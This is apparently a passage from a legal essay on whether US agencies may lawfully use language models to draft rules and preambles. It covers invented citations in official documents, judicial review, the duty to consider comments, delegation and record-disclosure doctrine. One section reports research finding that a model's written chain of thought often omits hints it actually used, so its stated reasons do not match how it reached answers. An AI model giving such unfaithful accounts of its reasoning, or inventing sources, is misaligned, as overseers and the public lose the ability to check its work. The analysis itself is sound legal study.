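Invented sources have already reached official publications. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on Americans' health. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the report misdescribed some studies and cited others that nobody could find, and many people suspected that AI had produced part of it. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations appeared in official or quasi-official documents.

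The MAHA report was not a rule, so no court had to review it under the APA. But if an agency relied on a report like that to justify a rule, the missing studies would weaken the rule's support.

In August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed notices with similar faults in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026). HHS had changed the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring programmes to teach abstinence and "body literacy". Cooper found that, of seven articles cited in the department's notices to applicants, two appeared to be invented and three did not exist in the journals named. He called such references "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", but this was an inference from the pattern and does not prove how HHS wrote the notices.

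The judge held that the new policy was probably arbitrary and stopped HHS from applying it while the case continued. The false citations counted against the department, but its policy had larger problems. Congress had paid for a range of proven methods, and unrebutted evidence indicated that abstinence-only teaching generally didn't work. HHS's own notices acknowledged that there was almost no evidence for body literacy. Even if every citation had been genuine, the department would still have had to explain these problems.

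### When an agency must defend its method

Agencies have long used mathematical models to predict, for example, how pollution will spread or how an animal population will change. Courts do not expect these models to be perfect, but they require the agency to explain the model's assumptions and method, understand its limits, and give a full analytical defence of any part that someone challenges.

Ascher and Lewis argue that the same duty covers language models. In their view, an agency that uses one in rulemaking must explain how it chose the model, wrote the prompts and checked the results, and why it considers the results reliable. They think rubber-stamping the output without that explanation would be arbitrary.

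The claim is strong when the agency uses the output as evidence. Suppose a preamble reports that a language model sorted 40,000 comments and classified only 3% as mentioning safety. The agency is relying on that number, so a challenger can reasonably ask how often the model misses comments about safety. The claim is weaker when the model only helped with the wording. If staff have checked every source and calculation in the preamble, the rule rests on those, and an agency does not normally have to explain how it chose the junior lawyer who wrote the first draft. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional and leave less extreme uses of AI for later analysis.

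Two examples in the Harvard Law Review note *Machine Rulemaking* help draw this line, although the note is about models that predict outcomes from data, not drafting tools. In one, the SEC's model flags companies that lend securities for short periods as likely rule-breakers. The SEC confirms the pattern from its own enforcement records and writes a disclosure rule. Because the agency can justify that rule without the model, ordinary review applies. In the other, a model predicts that drugs with a certain combination of features will harm children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't explain the prediction or confirm it from past cases, but requires extra testing because the model has done well in trials. The FDA's reason is the model's reliability, so it has to defend the model.

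The note concludes that the FDA could probably pass arbitrary-and-capricious review by explaining how it had designed, trained and tested the model, but that passing would probably mean little because a carefully built model can still produce an irrational result. Amazon spent years on software to rank job applicants and found that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The designers tried to correct the bias but could not guarantee that the software would not discriminate in some other way, and they scrapped it. Similarly, an agency might feed a model data on every factor that a statute requires the agency to consider, yet be unable to tell whether the model had ignored all but one.

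Judges can test the assumptions of older models more easily than those of machine-learning models. In *Alaska v. Lubchenco* (2011), a federal court reviewed a government forecast of the beluga whale population in an Alaskan inlet. The model included an allowance for whales eaten by killer whales, and a judge can ask whether such an allowance is reasonable. In a machine-learning model, nobody can say which part accounts for killer whales.

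Supporters of AI in rulemaking reply that courts defer most to agencies on technical questions, citing *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), which concerned the risk of leaks from stored nuclear waste. On the note's narrower reading, the Supreme Court deferred because the question was uncertain and lay within the agency's special expertise. An agency's use of a complicated tool does not necessarily meet either condition. The FDA, for example, is expert in drugs, not machine learning. Sorting comments involves some judgment, but anyone can check whether a letter mentions a particular cost by reading it, so an agency that got this wrong would have little claim to extra deference.

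As a remedy, the note proposes that agencies publish yearly reports on the models they use in their rules, including error rates and odd results, and that the public be able to challenge the models' continued use. That would suit a rule under which a model keeps making decisions, such as ranking benefit claims. It would be less useful for a model-drafted preamble, whose text doesn't change after publication.

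### Forecasts and plausible sentences

In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, raises an objection that would apply even if a model never invented a source. He asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its national ozone limit of 70 parts per billion. ChatGPT recommended 60 and gave reasons. He argues that the EPA could not lawfully base a rule on that answer, because a rule needs a forecast of how different limits would affect people's health and the economy. ChatGPT had instead produced words that were likely to follow his question, and it could draw on much of the existing writing about ozone to do so.

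Testing cannot easily show whether a model's answer is right. An agency can score a tool that reads dates from forms on thousands of forms, but the EPA sets basically one national limit for each pollutant, so nobody can count how often a model gets the limit right. Confident wording is not reliable evidence either. Gemini told users who had won two college football games before either had started, and it was right about one of them. Coglianese concludes that officials will have to validate a model's policy advice by doing much the same impact analysis as before.

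An AI model can still help with that analysis. Coglianese accepts that an agency could lawfully use a validated tool to help make policy, and that it would probably act arbitrarily if it deliberately refused to use a tool proven to be better than people. Current AI models can write and run software. For ozone, one could run an established exposure model for limits of 60, 65 and 70, compare the estimated illnesses and list its assumptions for staff to check. The forecast would then come from data and equations that other people could rerun, and a court could review it like any other technical model.

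This answers much of Coglianese's objection, but ChatGPT's recommendation still isn't a reason for the rule. Someone has to decide how strict a limit a given amount of illness justifies, and the preamble has to explain that decision. An agency could also test a model's forecasts against older rules whose effects are now known, but the model's training data may include those effects, which would make its forecasts look more accurate than they would be for a new rule.

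### An invented repeal, with two errors

Imagine that a federal safety agency requires coach companies to fit alarms that warn of low tyre pressure. The agency has a model draft a repeal, staff skim the draft, and the agency publishes it. The preamble contains two reasons:

- The alarms do not reduce crashes. The only source is a 2019 study by Hartwell and Osei, which does not exist.
- The alarms cost operators $40 million a year. This figure comes from genuine invoices in the record.

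During the comment period, a drivers' union proposed that the agency keep the alarms for long-distance coaches, where a burst tyre is most dangerous, and exempt the local fleets that bear most of the cost. The preamble does not address this compromise.

The repeal would very likely fail review because of this omission. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court accepted that an agency need not consider every conceivable alternative, but it faulted the agency for not considering an airbag requirement, since airbags were already an option under the existing standard. The union's compromise is also a narrower version of the existing rule, and a commenter had proposed it to the agency. A judge might think of good reasons for rejecting it, such as the difficulty of telling the two kinds of coach apart, but under *Chenery* the judge can't uphold the repeal on reasons the agency did not give.

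The false study may matter less. Section 706 of the APA tells courts to take "due account" of "the rule of prejudicial error", which means that a mistake that made no difference should not undo a decision. In a 2009 case about veterans' benefits, under a statute with the same wording, the Supreme Court put the burden on the challenger to show that the error did harm. Whether Hartwell and Osei did harm depends on what else the agency wrote:

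| What the preamble contains | Likely result for the false citation |
|---|---|
| Two genuine studies that support the same finding | Probably harmless, because the finding stands without the false one |
| No other support for the finding | Probably fatal, because the agency weighed $40 million against a benefit that it had no evidence to put at zero |
| No other support, but a reasoned statement that the agency would repeal the rule for its cost even if the alarms prevented some crashes | Possibly harmless, if the cost alone can justify the repeal |

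The third row matters because agencies often give several reasons for a decision. When one reason fails, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ordinarily throws out the decision unless it is certain that the agency would have made the same decision without that reason. The agency can provide that certainty by saying so clearly in the preamble.

The omission could also be harmless in rarer cases. If the statute required the same equipment on every coach, the agency could not have adopted the compromise, so sending the repeal back for the agency to consider it would be pointless. The law on such cases isn't fully settled. In a 2025 e-cigarette case, the FDA had told companies that their marketing plans were important, then refused their applications without evaluating the plans. The Supreme Court told the appeals court to reconsider whether that error was harmless.

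A false citation can also lead to a worse error. If Hartwell and Osei had appeared in the proposal, a commenter might have pointed out that no such study existed. An agency that repeated the citation in the final rule would then also have failed to answer a significant comment. Either that comment or a basic citation check would have let the agency fix the mistake easily. Although the union's compromise should be harder to miss in principle, it is easier to overlook in practice, because a reviewer would notice its absence only if they knew what the union had written.

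## Does the law require a person to do the reasoning?

A preamble with none of the faults described so far would probably survive review if a court read only its text. But section 553 of the APA also requires "consideration" of public comments, and a model can write a good answer to a comment that nobody at the agency has thought about.

Lawyers disagree about whether an agency that works this way breaks the law. Four answers from contributors to a 2026 symposium on the Notice & Comment blog cover most of the range of views.

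### Four answers

Jones and Ünel, of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University's law school, give the most permissive answer in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* They note that nothing in the APA forbids an agency to use software to gather information, summarise it or recommend a policy, and that agencies often rely on computer models already. The APA requires an agency to support its rule with evidence, answer significant comments and explain the rule coherently. Courts check the published text for these things, so a rule that has them will probably survive review however the agency drafted it, while one without them will fail even if the agency didn't use a language model.

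Jones and Ünel admit that the APA assumes a human decision-maker who can answer for the decision. They also think a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons might rule against it after learning that a model supplied them. But the last step of their argument is a prediction about what judges will do, which leaves open whether an agency that publishes a sound text without considering anything has obeyed section 553 or has violated it without being caught.

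Ascher and Lewis think that such an agency has not obeyed it. Their argument has four steps:

1. The APA lets an agency act only after considering the relevant material, and *State Farm* requires it to examine the data and articulate a satisfactory explanation.
2. Congress imposed these requirements because it expected agencies to reason their way through policy problems.
3. Text that a model produces counts as the agency's reasoning only if people at the agency engage with its substance.
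4. An official who rubber-stamps the text has not engaged with it, so the agency has abdicated its duties to deliberate and explain.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. The APA does not mention people, so Ascher and Lewis infer from its verbs, and from what Congress expected in 1946, that a person must do the reasoning. They claim only that this reading is plausible.

In *Ticking the Boxes*, Aida explains why Congress had no need to mention people when it wrote section 553. Only a person could then read a comment and answer it in writing, so a written answer was fair evidence that somebody had engaged with the point. She imagines HUD using DOGE's tool for a whole repeal, with someone looking over each draft. The notices might seem more responsive than usual, with fuller and more individual replies, although nobody at HUD had read even the best comments in full.

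That evidence was never perfect. Jones and Ünel observe that agencies largely settle a rule before they take comments, and that interest groups comment mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit. Aida accepts that officials can be committed to a position. But she thinks that having to write a defence of it sometimes changes their minds, and that they lose that chance when a model writes the first draft.

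Dooling (2025), in the law review article *Ghostwriting the Government*, turns that thought into a legal rule for officials who issue text that someone else wrote. She argues that regulators have a stronger legal duty than judges or legislators to put their reasons in writing. Writing is also how people find out whether their reasons hold up. A judge may settle on a result, start the opinion and discover that it can't be written. Because officials who skip the writing can easily skip the thinking too, she concludes that those who owe the public reasons may not hand the writing to an outsider, whether a lobbyist, a contractor or a machine. Her symposium essay extends the rule to editing an outsider's draft, because a busy official tends to accept the framing of the text on the screen.

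A rule is the work of the whole agency, so a cabinet secretary may sign one that career staff wrote.

Writing and thinking tend to go together, but an official can test her reasons in a two-hour argument with colleagues and let somebody else write them up, and many people have written a memo without thinking about it. Section 553 also requires the agency to "incorporate" a statement of basis and purpose in the rule, and an agency can incorporate words that it did not write. Dooling makes a strong case that drafting is good discipline, but that does not by itself show that the law requires an agency to do its own drafting.

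Orbea and Froude work at Democracy Forward, the group that obtained the SweetREX documents. In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, they want courts to review a rule more closely the more discretion Congress left to the agency, the more substantive the AI's work, and the more the rule affects people's rights or safety. They don't propose a fixed line.

They contrast two laws that leave agencies different amounts of discretion. Congress told the FDA to refuse tobacco products that are not "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which leaves the agency many value judgments that a model might end up making. It told the SEC much more precisely to make listed companies disclose their use of minerals from the war in Congo. How the agency uses the model also matters. An expert who asks a model for a fact and its source is using something like a search engine, but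 an agency that gives a model all the comments and asks for a proposed rule has handed over the weighing of the evidence. Their example of a high-stakes decision is a policy on where to house pregnant teenage migrants who arrived without their parents.

Courts normally give an agency more room under a broad statute, so judges would have to defer more and review more closely in the same case. Orbea and Froude accept this, saying that wider discretion brings a duty to take greater care with AI. *Fox* is a bigger problem because the majority found no basis in the APA for reviewing a change of policy more searchingly than any other decision. A court would give the same answer to a challenger who wanted tougher review because the agency had used a model. The three factors work better as a guide to what an agency has to explain in a particular case.

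### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set the maximum rates that market agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City Stock Yards, and fifty suits followed. The statute required a "full hearing" before he set rates. The firms alleged that he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument, and knew the case only from talking to his employees. An assistant had listened to the oral argument but took no responsibility for the decision.

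In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), livestock market firms alleged that the Secretary of Agriculture had set their maximum rates without hearing or reading the evidence. The Supreme Court held that the firms were entitled to prove this and, if they did, to have the order set aside. Chief Justice Hughes wrote, "The one who decides must hear."

The Court also rejected the argument that judges need only ask whether the evidence supports the findings and the findings support the order, which is close to the argument Jones and Ünel make. Hughes explained that the law gives an official's findings weight because it assumes that the official addressed the evidence. The Secretary's order recited "careful consideration of the entire record", but the Court refused to treat such recitals as conclusive proof that he had done so. In Raso's baggage experiment, the model put nearly the same phrase into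 its draft.

Ascher and Lewis can use *Morgan* only by analogy. The Court tied the duty to the words "full hearing" and to a proceeding that resembled a trial, and ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking has no such hearing. But Hughes wrote that the deciding officer must "consider and appraise" the evidence, and ten years later Congress used the word "consideration" in section 553.

The opinion is less useful to Dooling because it concerns who must weigh the evidence, not who must write. Hughes accepted that examiners may take evidence and that "competent subordinates" may sift and analyse it. When the case returned in 1938, the Supreme Court held the order void for lack of a full hearing. Subordinates had prepared the findings, but the justices objected that the firms had no fair chance to learn the government's claims and answer them.

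### The agency and the computer

The older case closest to AI is *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to federal rules. In 1979 the EPA had limited sulphur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants. The agency let plants that burned low-sulphur coal remove as little as 70% of their sulphur dioxide, rather than requiring every plant to remove 90%. It defended this choice with an econometric model, a set of equations that forecast how each option would affect emissions, costs and fuel use in 1995. The Sierra Club argued that the model was too speculative to rely on.

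The judges agreed that such models are imperfect and open to manipulation but let the EPA use this one. They named three safeguards: the agency exposes its assumptions and data to public comment, it admits what is uncertain, and ultimate responsibility for the policy stays "with the agency rather than the computer".

EPA officials took responsibility for weighing the emissions and costs that the model estimated. After the EPA published the rule, it reran the model with the Sierra Club's assumptions about oil prices and nuclear power. For the first time, the model projected lower national emissions under the stricter uniform standard, by 100,000 tons. The EPA kept its rule anyway, reasoning that the extra reduction would cost $1.8 billion and that it could protect national parks in the West by other means.

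*Costle* doesn't settle the present dispute, because "responsibility" has two meanings. It can mean that an agency signs a rule and defends it in court, which Jones and Ünel can accept without weakening their argument, or that the agency makes the choice itself, as the EPA did. The judges seem to have meant the second, since they wrote about "the policy decision" and wanted modelling to widen the policymaker's options. They had no reason to imagine software that could do the calculation, make the trade-off and write a paragraph defending both.

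### Is a model an outsider?

Another line of cases stops agencies from giving away power Congress gave them. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to decide which network parts established telephone companies had to lease to new competitors. The FCC had to consider, among other things, whether competitors would be impaired without those parts. The FCC left much of that judgment to state commissions, market by market.

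The D.C. Circuit struck the arrangement down in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004). The court held that an agency may normally pass decisions to its own subordinates, but not to outsiders, public or private, without positive evidence that Congress allowed it. The agency remains accountable for what its subordinates decide, but when an outsider decides, the public cannot easily tell whom to blame, and the outsider may pursue aims that the agency doesn't share.

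The court allowed outsiders to collect facts and recommend policies if the agency makes the final decision. But an agency may not "rubber-stamp" other people's decisions and call them advice, and vaguely claiming to have the last word does not fix this. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025) to a private company that helps set the charges for a telephone subsidy fund. *Supreme Court Upholds FCC Universal Service Fund Against Nondelegation Challenge* (2025), a summary by the law firm Weil, quotes the majority's test that an agency may enlist private parties for recommendations while it "retains decision-making power".

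Dooling counts AI systems among the outside interests, but the comparison is loose. The state commissions' decisions would have taken effect without the FCC's approval, whereas a model's draft has no force until an official issues it, and a secretary who signs a rule cannot easily shift the blame for it to Gemini. The worry about an outsider's aims applies better, because a private company trains the model, and in Raso's experiment the draft moved towards the airlines' position although no prompt asked for that.

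A court could avoid classifying the model. If an agency may not adopt a state commission's decision without reviewing it, it is hard to see why the agency may adopt a program's decision without review.

### Closed minds

Ascher and Lewis also ask whether relying on a model could show that an agency had prejudged a rule. Due process disqualifies an official from a rulemaking on a clear and convincing showing that he or she has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to it. The D.C. Circuit adopted that test in 1979, when it let the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission stay on a rulemaking about television advertising aimed at children even though he had already publicly criticised such advertising. Ascher and Lewis know of no challenger who has met the test.

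They suggest AI might change this. Even an opinionated person can be persuaded, but the right prompt may leave a model unable to admit that a critic has a point. Aida gives the example of telling a model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". A manager can give a junior employee the same order, but the employee may develop qualms while drafting.

However, the test concerns the official's mind, not the drafting tool. An official who orders a one-sided rebuttal can still read it, find it unconvincing and change the rule. The Supreme Court also refused to widen the inquiry in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), which concerned rules that let employers with religious or moral objections leave contraception out of their health plans. The government had put the rules into effect before it took comments and then finalised them almost unchanged, and an appeals court found that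 it had not kept an open mind. The justices declined to apply an open-mindedness test because the APA's text contains none.

Part of Ascher and Lewis's argument survives that reasoning. Although the statute doesn't mention open-mindedness, it does use the word "consideration," and a court has to give that word some meaning. A judge who takes the approach of *Little Sisters* would probably give it a modest meaning and look for consideration in the documents, by checking whether the agency asked for comments, received them and answered them. On that reading, a model could produce most of the proof.

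### Staff and contractors already write the drafts

Officials have long signed documents that other people wrote, and agency heads rely on staff, and sometimes contractors, to draft rules. Jones and Ünel note that agencies also frequently hire contractors to read and summarise comments. If an official's signature can turn a contractor's text into the agency's reasons, it's not obvious why it can't do the same for a model's text. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher concedes that none of the risks is entirely new, since senior officials have always had to delegate to fallible subordinates.

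A career lawyer who drafts a preamble is part of the agency, and *U.S. Telecom* treats her as such. If she has worked through the evidence, the agency has too, even if the secretary only skims the result. When a model drafts the preamble and the secretary only skims it, perhaps nobody at the agency has worked through the evidence.

Other replies rest on what models lack. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, argues that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has some experience of, while a model only predicts the next piece of text. Ascher mentions professional accountability, and Aida mentions the employee's qualms. These differences are matters of degree, since some employees never object and some current models decline to argue a plainly wrong legal position. An official who wants compliance can choose a compliant employee, just as they can choose the prompt.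 But the differences can be large. An employee who drafts a bad rebuttal may come away with doubts and mention them to a colleague, which a model working from a single prompt won't do.

Contractors are the harder comparison because they are outsiders and a busy agency may sign their work with little thought. Dooling would keep contractors from writing preambles too. That position is consistent, but it would rule out a familiar practice, and the case law allows outsiders to give advice. Ascher and Lewis can account for contractors more easily, because their reasoning would give a contractor's draft the same legal standing as a model's. An agency could lawfully use either as help, but not as a replacement for its own consideration. Human authorship is not a complete defence, since the D.C. Circuit has warned that relying on severely skewed staff summaries may breach the duty to consider comments.

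Jones and Ünel think AI mainly changes scale and speed. A contractor who spends three months on a preamble usually sends drafts and questions along the way, and staff learn the issues by responding. If a model writes the preamble in 20 minutes, staff receive only the finished document. Ascher therefore wants agencies to ask a model for no more text than their staff can review.

### When a model's stated reasons do not explain its answer

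A model asked for an emission limit will supply a number and a justification. Jones and Ünel point out that staff may be unable to confirm that the justification reflects how the model arrived at the number. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping bases a legal objection on this gap, using *Chenery*. If a model produces an answer by one process and an explanation by another, the explanation resembles the reasons that agencies offer after a decision, which courts refuse to consider. Ping therefore thinks that a model's explanation should match its actual process and be accurate and detailed enough for others to reproduce the result.

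Asking a model to write out its reasoning in steps, called chain-of-thought prompting, does not guarantee that the steps match how it reached its answer. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers put hints in test questions and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint only about a quarter of the times it used one. The same year, according to EMARKETER's *Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta*, 40 researchers from leading AI companies and elsewhere warned that models were moving towards reasoning that people cannot read. Written steps can also make checking harder. Ping cites a study in which they reduced the number of invented facts but hid the usual signs of those that remained.

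The main reply is that courts review the reasons an agency adopts. *Chenery* has never required an agency's stated grounds to be what first suggested the decision. A toxicologist may choose a limit by instinct and then spend a month checking whether the evidence supports it, and a court reviews that month's work. If staff check a model's suggestion against the record and adopt the reasons the record supports, the model's internal process matters no more than the toxicologist's instinct.

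This reply works only if somebody has tested and adopted the reasons. An official who signs a recommendation without examining it has no reasons of her own for the agency to state. The preamble then contains a justification that did not persuade her and may not have produced the model's recommendation. The reply also does not help an agency that offers a model's output as evidence.

### How lawyers elsewhere ask the question

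Some foreign courts do inquire into the decision-maker's mind. Pasquale recounts *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a proposed development on land that First Nations women held sacred. A statute required a minister to consider representations from the public, and he had relied on a summary of some important ones. The judges held that he had to know what the representations said. Justice Kiefel wrote that a minister who reads only a summary is considering "someone else's view of them". Pasquale wants courts to revive doctrines of this kind for AI. But the Australian statute placed the duty on a minister personally, while the APA places it on an agency. Pasquale also notes that American cases emphasise explanation, while the Australian ones emphasise consideration.

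UK lawyers often frame the question as one about discretion. The UK and Australia, unlike the United States, have a doctrine that an official with discretion must actually exercise it, so a person affected by a decision can argue that an official who relied too heavily on software did not decide at all. AUSPUBLAW's *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025) lists as a novel question whether a model's source code and training data could satisfy a duty to give reasons. Tomlinson and McGurk, in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Law*, explain that the ordinary principles of judicial review apply in principle, but very few disputes over government AI have reached a full judgment. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, has committed to examining whether automated decisions need their own legislation.

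### One preamble, written three ways

The four American answers are easiest to compare if the text stays the same. Take the invented repeal of the tyre-pressure rule and repair it, so that the preamble cites two genuine studies and gives a good reason for rejecting the drivers' union's compromise. The agency could have arrived at these exact words in three ways:

- **A model edits.** A staff lawyer writes the preamble. A model tightens the prose and suggests cuts, and she decides which to accept.
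- **A model drafts and an expert rewrites.** An engineer checks the model's sources against the record, discards its weak answer to the union and writes a better one.
- **A model drafts and an official signs.** The model writes everything, and the official approves it after 12 minutes, the figure in DOGE's plan.

None of the four answers covers exactly these facts, so the table applies each one's reasoning to them.

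| | Model edits a human draft | Model drafts, expert rewrites | Model drafts, official signs after 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Ünel | Survives | Survives | Probably survives, unless something makes the judge suspicious |
| Ascher and Lewis | Lawful | Probably lawful | Unlawful |
| Dooling | Probably lawful, if the lawyer controls the text | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Orbea and Froude | Light scrutiny | Closer scrutiny, because the model did substantive work on a safety rule | Closest scrutiny, and a court might reject the use of AI altogether |

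Dooling disagrees with Ascher and Lewis about the engineer's rewrite. The engineer has considered the evidence and the union's comment, and has replaced the reasons that failed. But she began with a draft that rejected the compromise. She might have accepted it if she had started from a blank page, and nobody can tell from the finished preamble whether she would have. Agencies can reduce this risk. Ascher would give reviewers the prompts along with the draft so they can check for loaded questions. Jones and Ünel prefer a model that offers three options, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, to one that offers a single recommendation. These precautions are sensible, but the cases don't support an outright ban on AI drafting, since *Morgan* let subordinates analyse the evidence and *U.S. Telecom* let outsiders give advice.

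The 12-minute approval is different because a person can read perhaps 3,000 words in that time. The SEC's 179 double-spaced pages of reasons for its share-repurchase rule would have run to about 45,000. An official who approved a preamble of that length in 12 minutes could not have read the answer to the union's letter or the letter itself.

The length of the final review is not decisive by itself. If staff had debated the alarms and the compromise for weeks before anyone opened the model, the agency would have considered the issues, and the model would only have written up a human decision. A brief last look would then be ordinary. DOGE's estimate left no time for weeks of debate.

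Without them, the agency has probably broken the law. *U.S. Telecom* forbids rubber-stamping, though a court would have to extend it from outside bodies to software. *Morgan* requires whoever decides to weigh the evidence, though it involved a more formal kind of proceeding, and *Costle* leaves policy decisions to the agency. *Little Sisters* is the best authority on the agency's side, but it concerned officials accused of ignoring objections, not officials who never learned what the objections were. Jones and Ünel may still be right about the outcome, because the preamble is sound and a challenger would first have to find out about the 12 minutes.

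## Would a court learn that a model wrote the rule?

A challenger who sued over the tyre-pressure repeal would probably never learn that an official had approved it in 12 minutes. The court would receive the preamble, the comments and the studies that the agency chose to file, and none of these would show who or what wrote the preamble. Several long-standing doctrines also keep challengers from asking.

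### What the agency has to hand over

The APA tells a court to review "the whole record, or those parts of it cited by a party". Alter (2020), in *A Record of What?*, calls this limit on the evidence the "record rule". The agency assembles the record itself, usually after somebody sues, and certifies that it is complete. Judges presume that officials have done this properly, as they do with official duties generally. A challenger can ask the court to add a missing document, but needs concrete grounds to believe that it exists and that the agency considered it. Outsiders will rarely have such grounds for an AI chat session on a staff lawyer's laptop.

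Even a chat session that everyone knows about may stay out of the administrative record. In 2017 the Justice Department affirmed its position that "deliberative" material, meaning anything that reflects an agency's thinking before it decides, is not part of the record. According to *Deliberating the Administrative Record and Deliberative Materials*, this category is broader than the documents an agency could withhold as privileged. The difference matters because an agency that claims a privilege normally has to list what it is withholding, and a judge can inspect the listed items. The agency doesn't have to list material that was never part of the record. The D.C. Circuit accepted that view in a 2019 fisheries case, *Oceana v. Ross*, unless someone shows that the agency acted in bad faith.

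Courts protect deliberation so that officials can argue frankly and raise bad ideas, but the protection also covers less admirable conduct. Wagner (2021), a law professor, told a House subcommittee that political officials had revised technical analyses out of public view and that the executive branch treated those changes as exempt from disclosure.

The remaining barrier comes from the Kansas City stockyards litigation. In 1936 the Supreme Court let livestock firms try to prove that Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace had not weighed the evidence before setting their rates. After he set the rates again in 1939, the firms questioned him under oath about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), known as *Morgan IV*, the Court said he should never have been questioned, because administrators, like judges, should not be cross-examined about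 how they reached a decision. Officials still had to consider the evidence, but challengers lost the most direct way to prove that an official had not.

A prompt can record an official's thinking more fully than a deposition would, so agencies will argue that the principle of *Morgan IV* protects prompts too, although that case concerned testimony rather than documents.

### When courts look behind the record

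In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had approved a highway through a Memphis park without giving reasons, and the government defended the decision with affidavits written for the lawsuit. The Supreme Court rejected the affidavits and told the trial judge to review the full record that had been before the Secretary. If that record did not explain the decision, the judge could question the officials involved. But where an agency had made findings at the time of its decision, the Court required "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before officials could be questioned. A rule that went through notice and comment comes with a preamble giving the agency's reasons, so a challenger to an AI-drafted rule would have to meet this stricter test.

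*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which challengers made the strong showing of bad faith needed to get evidence beyond the agency's record. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said the Justice Department had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. After states and advocacy groups sued, the government filed a supplementary memorandum in which the Secretary disclosed that he had been considering the question before that request. The trial judge then ordered the government to complete the record, which grew by some 12,000 pages, and allowed depositions. The new material showed that the Secretary had wanted the question from early in his tenure and that his staff had looked for another department to request it.

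Chief Justice Roberts, writing for five justices on this point, concluded that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". The Court had found that the evidence before the Secretary could support his choice, so the decision failed solely because of what the extra material revealed about how he reached it. Jones and Ünel predict that a rule that is sound on its face will survive, and this case is the main precedent against that prediction.

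Evidence that a model wrote the rule would help only some challengers. If an official wanted to repeal the tyre-pressure rule as a favour to coach operators and asked a model for a respectable justification, the prompt would prove pretext, meaning that the stated reason was not the real one. Ascher and Lewis think rubber-stamping also risks a finding of contrivance, but an official who signs a model's recommendation unread may have no hidden motive. Her fault is having no reasons of her own. The Court also accepted in the census case that an agency head may arrive with a policy preference and look for support, and that unstated motives alongside the stated one don't invalidate a decision. A prompt such as "give the best arguments for repeal" would therefore prove little, since managers give staff the same instruction.

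The prompts may also be the best evidence of bad faith, but a challenger needs evidence of bad faith to get them. In the census case, the government's own filing solved this problem for the challengers. For an AI-drafted rule, a leak might help, like the Transportation Department meeting notes that ProPublica obtained, or a citation to a study that does not exist. Such a citation is good evidence that somebody failed to check, and it may persuade a judge to ask whether the record is complete, but carelessness falls short of bad faith.

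Judges may be growing more willing to allow discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence between the parties. Bloomberg Law's *Discovery Orders to Infuse Light Into APA Challenges* (2025) described discovery as the exception in APA suits, but predicted that trial courts would allow more of it in 2026, including some deliberative material. Constitutional claims offer another route because, as Currey argues in a Yale Law Journal note, it is uncertain how far the record rule applies to them. ChatGPT prompts came out in a case over cancelled humanities grants. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Judicial Wakeup Call on Government by AI*, the court in that case attributed the model's classifications to the government "for constitutional purposes".

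### Do prompts and outputs belong in the record?

A separate line of cases requires agencies to publish technical material even when no one has shown bad faith. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the EPA had limited emissions from cement plants, relying partly on tests at existing plants. Manufacturers could not get the full results and procedures in time to comment on them. The D.C. Circuit sent the limits back to the agency, holding that an agency may not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

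The same court applied the principle in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), which concerned radio interference from internet service over power lines. The FCC had released its staff's studies but blacked out passages it said it had not relied on. The court ordered it to release those passages, because an agency that relies on a study can't disclose only the parts that support its position.

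Agencies must already disclose the "critical factual material" behind a proposal and explain the assumptions and method of any computer model. Ascher argues in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* that these duties may extend to AI, but concedes that they may not cover every use of it. Three kinds of material from the tyre-pressure repeal show which uses the duties probably cover.

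Suppose the figure of $40 million a year had come from a model instead of the operators' invoices. Staff asked the model to estimate the cost of alarms on 50,000 coaches and told it to assume that a set of alarms costs $1,600 and lasts two years. That comes to $800 a coach each year, or $40 million in total. If a set lasts eight years, the annual cost falls to $10 million. Because the result depends on an assumption in the prompt, the prompt is part of the method, and *Portland Cement* requires the agency to publish it in time for operators and unions to comment. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit overturned SEC conditions on mutual-fund boards because the agency had estimated the costs partly from material outside the rulemaking record, which commenters had no chance to dispute.

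If an engineer rejects a preamble that a model wrote and starts again, the discarded draft stays out of the administrative record unless there are signs of bad faith. The agency did not rely on the draft for any fact, and a court reviews only the reasons that the agency adopted. The draft would also count as deliberative. In *U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service v. Sierra Club* (2021), the Supreme Court let agencies withhold draft opinions that turned out to be their last word on a proposal, because officials had still treated them as preliminary.

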